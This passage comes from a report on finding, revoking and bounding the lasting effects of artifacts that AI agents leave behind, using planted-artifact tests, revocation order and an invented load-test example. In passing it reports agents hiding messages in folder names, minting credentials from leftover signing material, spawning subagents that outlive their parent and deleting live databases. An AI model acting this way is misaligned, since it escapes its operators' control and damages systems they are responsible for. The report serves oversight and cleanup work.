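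Commits with no mark make this estimate too low, because neither search can find them. The 78% comes only from commits that Claude's account made, where the default signature is more likely to survive. It is weak evidence of how often a signature survives when a developer edits the message or commits the agent's work by hand.

False hits, however, make the estimate too high. The rough correction that reduced the commits found to about 666,000 genuine ones also reduces the estimated total to about 845,000.

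The ordinary 95% margin of error for the 1.08 million is about 6,600 commits, or 0.6%, which is tiny compared with the effect of either problem. A large dataset reduces chance variation, but it doesn't make the two searches independent or their matches correct.

### Planting artifacts with known locations

An operator can measure recall directly by creating artifacts whose locations it already knows and checking whether the inventory finds them. Software engineers use a similar method called defect seeding, in which they add artificial defects to a program before testing it. According to Briand and colleagues, Harlan Mills proposed this method in 1972.

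For agents, the test could work as follows:

1. List the kinds of artifact that the agents can create, separating those from direct commands, scripts and automatic services.
2. Have test runs create a known number of each kind, and store the answer key where neither the agents nor the inventory software can read it.
3. Create some similar artifacts through other runs and human accounts, so that the test also measures precision.
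4. Have somebody who hasn't seen the answer key run the usual inventory.
5. Compare the results with the key and calculate recall for each kind.
6. Delete everything on the key.

Planted access keys should have no permissions, and planted posts should go on test sites or sites whose owners have agreed.

The following results are invented. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals, which work well for small samples. Khosravani and Mockus used them for the precision of their searches.

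| Kind of artifact | Planted | Found | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace files | 20 | 20 | 100% | 84–100% |
| Cloud resources from direct commands | 20 | 19 | 95% | 76–99% |
| Cloud resources from scripts | 20 | 12 | 60% | 39–78% |
| Posts on outside sites | 20 | 3 | 15% | 5–36% |

Overall recall is 54 of 80, or 68%, but it depends on the mix of artifacts the operator planted. With the same recall for each kind, an inventory would find about 92% of the artifacts from a run that left 45 files and 5 posts, but only 32% from one that left 10 files and 40 posts. Recall by kind is therefore more useful than overall recall.

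Finding all 20 planted files doesn't prove that the inventory finds every file. To raise the lower end of the interval to 95%, the operator would have to plant 73 files and find all of them. The files should also come from many separate runs. If one script creates all 73, the inventory may find or miss them all for the same reason, and they may provide little more evidence than a single file.

The results can also help estimate how many real artifacts exist. If the inventory finds 12 of 20 planted script-made resources and 9 real ones, the estimated total of real ones is 9 × 20 / 12, or 15. This is capture-recapture with the answer key as one of the lists. Because the operator wrote the key, planted items can't be missing from it just because they were hard to detect.

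This estimate still assumes that planted and real artifacts are equally easy to find. Briand and colleagues cite an objection that artificial defects are much easier to find than natural ones, and the same could be true of planted artifacts. An engineer asked to plant a cloud resource will probably create an ordinary machine with a sensible name, whereas OpenAI's agents hid messages in folder names and split files into hundreds of pieces. A good test should include strange cases like these, but it can include only the kinds that somebody has thought of.

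It isn't clear whether anyone has published a complete test of this kind for AI agents, covering files, cloud resources and outside sites. NSync's evaluation is similar. Yang, Guan and colleagues injected 372 realistic changes, drawn from authoritative examples of cloud operations, into five Terraform projects, so they knew what the correct result should be. NSync succeeded within three attempts in 97% of cases, compared with 71% for an ordinary Claude agent. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 80%, against 49% for the Claude agent. The one-attempt figure is more relevant to an operator, who has no answer key for choosing the best of three results. However, these scores measure correct updates to IaC files, not the share of an agent's artifacts that an inventory finds.

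Studies of agents have tested parts of the problem. Yu and colleagues audited their file comparisons in all 509 sandboxes of their main study, but they excluded remote services. METR's check of 100 messages tested attribution but not recall.

### What an inventory report should contain

A list of artifacts is hard to interpret unless readers know where the operator looked and how well its methods work. For the load test, a report might contain the following, with the invented recall figures from above:

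| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Boundary | One workspace, one repository and all regions of one cloud account; outside sites not enclosed |
| Sources | Tool log, workspace comparison, repository marks, tag search, control-plane log and network log |
| Dates | Run on 6 November 2026, 14:00–16:00; scans at 16:30; logs collected at 18:00 |
| Result | Eleven artifacts, of which ten confirmed and one recorded but not checked (11); one lead (12) |
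| Recall by kind | Workspace files 84–100%; direct cloud resources 76–99%; script-made cloud resources 39–78%; outside posts 5–36% |
| Known blind spots | Network traffic from the virtual machine, anything the scheduled job creates after the scans, and copies on colleagues' computers |

The sources section should also mention any log that was switched off, incomplete or already expired. The recall figures should come with the date of the planted test and the settings in use, because a new agent framework or cloud service could make the figures obsolete. If the operator gives a capture-recapture estimate, the operator should name the two lists and explain why it considers them independent.

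Each entry should state whether the operator confirmed that the artifact exists, found only a record of its creation, or didn't check. The conclusion should be limited to what the operator can support, such as "We found no other artifacts in these sources as of 18:00 on 6 November" rather than "The agent left nothing else."

If somebody finds the paste a month later, the operator should publish a new version of the report and keep the old one, so that anyone who relied on the earlier list can see what was missing. The operator can also add public pastes to its next planted test.

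## Revoking what was found, and judging how long a run's influence lasts

Once an operator has an inventory, it has to decide what to do with each item. It may want to keep some artifacts, such as a useful commit. It can't simply delete the rest, because some are on other people's systems and others may be listed by mistake. Suppose the company that ran the load test wants to end the effects of all twelve.

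### How each artifact can end

Database researchers have dealt with a similar problem since 1987, when they proposed the saga, a long transaction made of steps that each have a compensating step. *Revisable by Design* (2026) applies the idea to agents and sorts their actions into four groups:

- actions that change nothing
- actions with an exact inverse
- actions that a compensating step can bring to an acceptable result
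- actions with no affordable compensation

*Task-State Governance* (2026) gives everyday examples of how reversibility varies. Clearing a draft text field is reversible, a cancellation message can compensate for a mistaken notification, and a completed financial settlement is irreversible.

These groups help the operator decide whether to allow an action. For revocation, the operator also needs to know who can end the artifact and whether it would be enough to wait for it to expire.

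| How it can end | Load-test artifacts | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The operator deletes it | Scratch script (1), session database (2), virtual machine (6), disk (7) | Backups and snapshots |
| The operator disables it | Access key (8), scheduled job (9) | Anything they have already created |
| It expires | Log store (10), if it has a retention period | Its contents until then |
| A compensating action reverses it | Instruction-file line (3), commit (4), pull request (5) | Version history, colleagues' copies |
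| Another party removes it | Paste (12) | Copies on other sites |
| Nobody can fully reverse it | Comment (11), once the tracker has emailed it to subscribers | The emails, and whatever readers did because of them |

An artifact can move down this table over time. The operator could have deleted the comment without a trace before the tracker sent its emails, and the commit before anyone copied it.

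*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have recorded that state in full, the operator must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. A workspace snapshot can meet the first condition for the instruction file, but no backup can meet the third for the comment.

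Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, his ratings matched the labels for 75 tools. He rated 67 as harder to undo than the label indicated and 6 as easier. An operator should therefore test an undo procedure before relying on it.

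### The order of work

The order of revocation matters because some artifacts can create others, and some are evidence of where others are.

1. **Stop the run and its subagents.** *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) notes that agents can start children that outlive their parent, so ending the main process may not be enough. A subagent that keeps running could replace whatever the operator deletes.
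2. **Disable keys and jobs that can create more.** This covers the access key (8) and the scheduled job (9), along with any identity that the run gave to its virtual machine. Disabling is quick, and the operator can reverse it if a colleague turns out to need the key.
3. **Preserve the evidence.** The operator copies the session database (2), the scripts, the logs and the machine's disk to storage that the agent can't reach.
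4. **Delete the resources in order of dependence.** The virtual machine (6) usually has to go before its disk (7), and the job before its log store (10), or the cloud service may create the log store again the next time the job runs.
5. **Ask third parties.** The operator sends the paste site the exact address of the page and proof that its own agent posted the text.
6. **Scan again.** The first scan may have missed things that the run created shortly before it stopped.

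If the paste contains a working password, the operator should change it immediately and contact the site at the same time. Changing the password makes every copy useless, including copies the operator will never find, while taking down the page removes only one copy.

The final scan should cover activity as well as objects. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* recommends recording when the agent's identity was disabled and when anything last acted under it. If the last action came after the identity was disabled, something still has access.

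### How revocation can destroy other people's work

Deleting from an inaccurate list can do more damage than the agent did. One of the first lists for the load test had fifteen items, but colleagues had created five of them during the same two hours. If the operator had deleted everything on the list, those five would have been deleted by mistake.

To reduce this risk, the operator should immediately delete only what the evidence connects directly to the run, and disable anything else it suspects. If it is unsure who owns a machine, it can switch the machine off, tell the likely owners and wait a week before deleting it. Disabling a machine can also cause harm, for example if it serves customers, but the operator can usually undo this within minutes.

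Even with a correct list of what an agent changed, undoing those changes can damage work that people added later. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files, Git and a small database. In the file tests, an agent edited a file and somebody else later edited another paragraph. Restoring the saved original erased the later edit every time. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's change and kept the other person's. When both had edited the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

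In the Git test, a contributor added a commit after the agent's. The documented undo command steps back by one commit, so it removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. In the database test, removing a table the agent had created also removed a row somebody had added later. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so a check against that state would have passed. The tests show that an undo procedure needs to check for later changes first, but they used too few cases, all small and prepared, to show how often this problem happens.

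This is harder when several agents work at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that if their actions interleave, compensating for one agent's work may require coordination with the others.

### Making revocation follow from the record

Ding and colleagues argue that an operator can undo external effects only if it records a handle for each one when the agent acts. A handle might be the identifier of a virtual machine or the address of a comment. The *Five-Plane* architecture goes further and requires every instruction with side effects to come with an explicit compensating instruction. In the load test, the virtual machine's entry would then contain the command to delete it, so nobody would have to work that out during an emergency.

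Leases and owner references can make revocation automatic, because the operator has to end only the token or the job at the top.

*Sandman* (2026), which describes a system that runs sandboxes for training coding agents, shows why such a backstop is useful. In a stress test, the system created 13,516 sandbox pods. Its manager deleted 7,612 and left 5,904 for Kubernetes to collect when the job ended. Up to 1,723 of those may have been in legitimate use, so at least 4,181 were surplus. The main fault was that cancelling a request could leave its pod running with nothing responsible for it, and the system then requested another. The paper's upper bound on the lost GPU time ranges from 974 to 1,347 hours, depending on the method.

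They later changed the software so that every pod kept an owner even if somebody cancelled the request. A short training run with the new version created 1,281 pods and left none behind. This test was much smaller than the first, and it doesn't cover resources that agents create themselves, because the training system created the pods.

Owner references don't always work immediately. In another *Sandman* case, pods remained for about ten minutes after their job ended. That delay is harmless for an idle pod, but it could matter for one with a powerful credential.

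### How often agents clean up after a repair

The available evidence on asking agents to clean up after themselves isn't encouraging, although it seems easier than building all this. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent software and model on 12 infrastructure tasks, such as repairing a storage system or restoring a database. Each combination attempted every task three times, and hidden checks examined the state of the system after each attempt.

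| What the checks tested | Passed | Total | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repair works | 1,276 | 1,395 | 91.5% |
| The repair survives a restart or similar event | 131 | 162 | 80.9% |
| No incident state, deployment residue or stale settings remain | 189 | 486 | 38.9% |

All the cleanup checks come from two tasks. One is based on a real incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server's identity no longer matched the central registry. Many agents restored the service, but only 1 of 54 attempts removed the marker showing that the incident was still open. The other task involved a misconfigured job scheduler, and agents passed 188 of its 432 cleanup checks, or 44%.

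Two tasks are too few to estimate how often agents leave cleanup undone in general. The checks also cover leftovers that existed before the agent started, such as the incident marker, so 38.9% isn't the share of their own artifacts that agents remove. However, all 18 combinations, including the one with the best overall score, left some cleanup undone. Operators should therefore treat an agent's cleanup as a first pass and run their own scan.

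Telling agents to clean up more aggressively has its own risk. Gao, Yang and colleagues also reviewed the available action logs for dangerous commands and found cases in which agents deleted live database copies or wiped a server to make it rejoin its group. These cases were rare. The review flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, only three of them for destructive changes to files, but one such command can do more harm than many forgotten files.

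### Retiring an agent that shares a token

Revoking everything from one run is easier than retiring an agent that has worked for months. Help Net Security describes an agent that shares an access token with two other automated systems. Nobody can tell which of the token's permissions belong to the agent. Revoking the token would break the other two systems, but leaving it active would let the agent keep its access.

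The operator can separate them in four steps:

1. Find every system that uses the token, from its settings and from the service's log.
2. Give each system that will stay its own credential with only the permissions it needs.
3. Watch for further use of the old token, for at least as long as the longest interval between scheduled jobs.
4. Disable the old token, check that the remaining systems still work, and then delete it.

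The third step can take a while, because a system that runs only at the end of each quarter may still need a token that has gone unused for a week.

Other systems may also depend on work the agent did without being assigned it. In Help Net Security's example, an agent keeps a customer record up to date, and a renewal system reads the record every Monday. After the agent is retired, the renewal system sends a quote based on old information. An inventory of what the agent created would list the record, but the operator also needs to know which systems read it.

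The article is an opinion piece from a company that sells a registry for AI systems, so the company has an interest in making manual retirement look unworkable. The article's main technical advice, to use short-lived credentials so that there is less to collect, doesn't depend on the product.

### How long a two-hour run can have effects

The inventory also helps determine a run's effective horizon, which is how long the run can keep affecting the world through what it left behind. This differs from the "time horizon" in reports on AI progress, which *The Horizon Gap* (2026) defines as the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent can complete at a given reliability. An agent with a time horizon of five minutes could still create a key that works for a year.

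If t(a) is the time until artifact a stops having effects, then the horizon H satisfies

H ≥ max t(a), taken over every artifact a in the inventory

A run's influence lasts at least as long as the longest-lived artifact on the list. Artifacts missing from the list could make it last longer than that, but not shorter.

The lifetimes below are assumptions for the invented load test, counted in days from the end of the run and without any revocation.

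| Artifact | Days | What ends its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Scratch script (1) | 30 | The operator wipes the workspace |
| Session database (2) | 30 | The operator wipes the workspace |
| Instruction-file line (3) | 1,460 | The project ends, after somebody committed the line |
| Commit (4) | 1,095 | Somebody rewrites the code |
| Pull request (5) | 60 | Somebody closes it |
| Virtual machine (6) | 14 | A colleague notices the cost |
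| Disk (7) | 180 | A review of storage finds it |
| Access key (8) | 365 | It expires |
| Scheduled job (9) | 730 | The company replaces the service |
| Log store (10) | 400 | Its retention period ends |
| Comment (11) | 1,825 | The tracker closes |
| Paste (12) | 3,650 | The paste site closes |

The horizon is ten years, because of the paste. An operator with a shorter list would get a smaller number:

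| List | Longest-lived item | Lower bound in days |
|---|---|---|
| Control-plane log | Scheduled job (9) | 730 |
| Workspace comparison | Instruction-file line (3) | 1,460 |
| Tool log | Comment (11) | 1,825 |
| Everything except the paste | Comment (11) | 1,825 |
| All twelve | Paste (12) | 3,650 |

The list without the paste still has a recall of 92%, because recall counts every artifact equally. But its bound is only half the true horizon, which depends on the paste alone.

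Revocation can make the difference larger. Suppose that within two days the operator deals with all eleven artifacts it knows about except the log store, which it leaves to expire. Leaving aside the emailed copies of the comment, the longest remaining lifetime on its list is then 400 days, but the true horizon is still 3,650 days.

When an artifact can create others, the operator has to count the artifact's own lifetime and those of its possible descendants. If the scheduled job makes a new one-year key on its last day, the job's effects can continue for 730 + 365 = 1,095 days.

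Most of these lifetimes are forecasts, and so are the bounds based on them. An observation gives a firmer bound. If the operator finds on day 200 that the access key still works, the horizon is at least 200 days, even if the key was expected to expire sooner.

### Upper bounds that cover unlisted artifacts

To put an upper bound on how long a run's influence lasts, the operator needs either a complete list of what the run created, with reliable end dates, or limits that apply to everything it could have created. Limiting the run to two hours isn't enough, because that restricts only how long the agent can act. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) makes a related point about training. Shortening the optimisation horizon (the period over which the system's objective counts rewards) removes some but not all of the ways the system can influence people's preferences.

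The following limits would cover artifacts that the operator never found:

| Limit | What it ends | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| No credential can outlive the one that created it | Keys and tokens | Credentials from outside services |
| The run's own cloud account closes after 30 days | Machines, disks, jobs and log stores | Data that somebody copied elsewhere |
| The operator destroys the workspace after 30 days | Files and local processes | Files that reached another system |
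| The run can reach only approved services | Posts on any other site | Posts on the approved services |

An expiry date on each key isn't enough if the key can create another. With keys that last 24 hours, a script can renew its access every day for years. Signing material is worse, because anyone who has it can make new credentials at any time, as OpenAI's agents did with files left by earlier agents. The time limit therefore has to apply to the whole chain of credentials, and the operator has to replace any signing key the run could have read.

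With all four limits in place, the load test could not have created the paste (12), as long as the network rule also covered the virtual machine. Everything in the workspace and the cloud account would end within 30 days, whether or not it was on a list. The operator would still need complete lists for the code repository and the issue tracker, but these are more realistic to get because both services can list what one account has posted. If the operator also reversed the changes there within 30 days, it could reasonably claim a horizon of at most 30 days for artifacts in these systems.

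Such a claim is true only if the limits worked. An exception in the network rules, or a cloud provider that keeps closed accounts recoverable for several months, would make it false. The operator should test the limits by having a harmless run try to break them.

### Does a trivial leftover count as influence?

Critics of this way of counting could argue that a horizon based on how long files exist would be long for nearly every run and so would mean little. If nobody ever opens the scratch script (1), keeping it for ten years wouldn't make the load test influential.

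The objection is right that an artifact doesn't count towards the horizon just because it exists. It counts only while it can affect something, so a file that no person or program can reach doesn't. But it is hard to judge in advance which leftover artifacts are harmless, especially where other agents will work.

Li and colleagues found that inherited work can limit what a later agent attempts. They looked at files that a correct solution had to change but that the earlier agent had left alone. Agents changed these files in 40.5% to 47.9% of runs when they started fresh, but in only 6.7% to 15.0% when they started from the earlier agent's work, although they often opened the files. The inherited work was a substantial attempt at the same task, so the result is weak evidence about how a stray script would affect a later agent.

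Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, studied much simpler traces. They treat an agent's environment as a possible form of memory and use "artifact" more narrowly to mean an observation that guarantees some other observation came before it. In their example, a reader folds the corner of a page. When she later sees the folded page, she knows she previously saw it unfolded, so she doesn't have to remember where she stopped.

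They prove that a history containing such an artifact has at least one observation that can be left out without losing information about what comes next. They also define an agent as having moved some of its memory into the environment if it would need more internal capacity to do equally well in a copy of the environment without the artifacts.

A test of this idea used simple learning programs trained to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. When the shortest path was visible, a program with 16 adjustable weights per action did better than one with 64 weights and no path. Without a path, programs of this type with fewer than 256 weights couldn't reach the goal. Even a randomly drawn path or a set of landmarks helped in some cases.

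In another test, the program's own movements left a trail that gradually faded. This trail also helped the program, and the evidence of external memory was statistically significant at one of the sizes tested. The program's objective did not reward leaving or following a trail. A trace can therefore affect later behaviour without anyone intending it to, and its influence can last only as long as the trace is visible.

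These programs were far simpler than agents built on language models, so the experiments don't show that such agents use stray files in the same way. But they suggest that how trivial a trace looks is a poor guide to whether it can have effects. It is more useful to ask what could read or run it.

The operator can answer much of the objection by giving two horizons. The shorter one covers artifacts that act or give access by themselves, such as machines, jobs and keys. For the load test this is 730 days, or 1,095 if the job could create a new key on its last day. The longer one, 3,650 days, also includes artifacts that have effects only if somebody reads or runs them. A manager deciding how urgently to act would look at the shorter horizon first, but an investigator looking for the cause of a later agent's behaviour would need the longer one.

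### Readers and copies that no inventory can hold

A more serious objection is that an artifact can keep affecting people after the operator deletes the original. A subscriber who read the comment (11) may have changed a product because of it, and somebody may have saved the paste (12) before the site removed it. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi treat the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

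The lower bounds still hold, because effects through readers can only lengthen the horizon. But once somebody has read a run's output, including output the operator wanted, no upper bound on the run's total influence holds. If an engineer reads the load test's results and redesigns the service, the run may affect the company for as long as the service exists.

The operator should therefore limit its claim to what remains in systems, and list disclosures separately. For the comment, it could record that the tracker had 40 subscribers, that the text was public for six hours, and that the operator deleted the original on 7 November. Some subscribers never open the email and others forward it, so the subscriber count isn't the number of readers, but the operator can use the subscriber list to send a correction.

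Software that offers to undo an agent's work should make the same distinction. The interface in *Task-State Governance* marks effects that it can't automatically compensate for, so users don't assume they can undo everything. An inventory could mark the comment as "deleted, already sent to subscribers" instead of "revoked".

The only way to prevent this kind of influence is to act before anyone reads the text. An operator could hold an agent's outside posts in a queue until a person approves them, which would have delayed the load test's comment by perhaps an hour. Approval takes time for every post, including harmless ones, so it makes most sense for agents that write to many people or handle confidential material.
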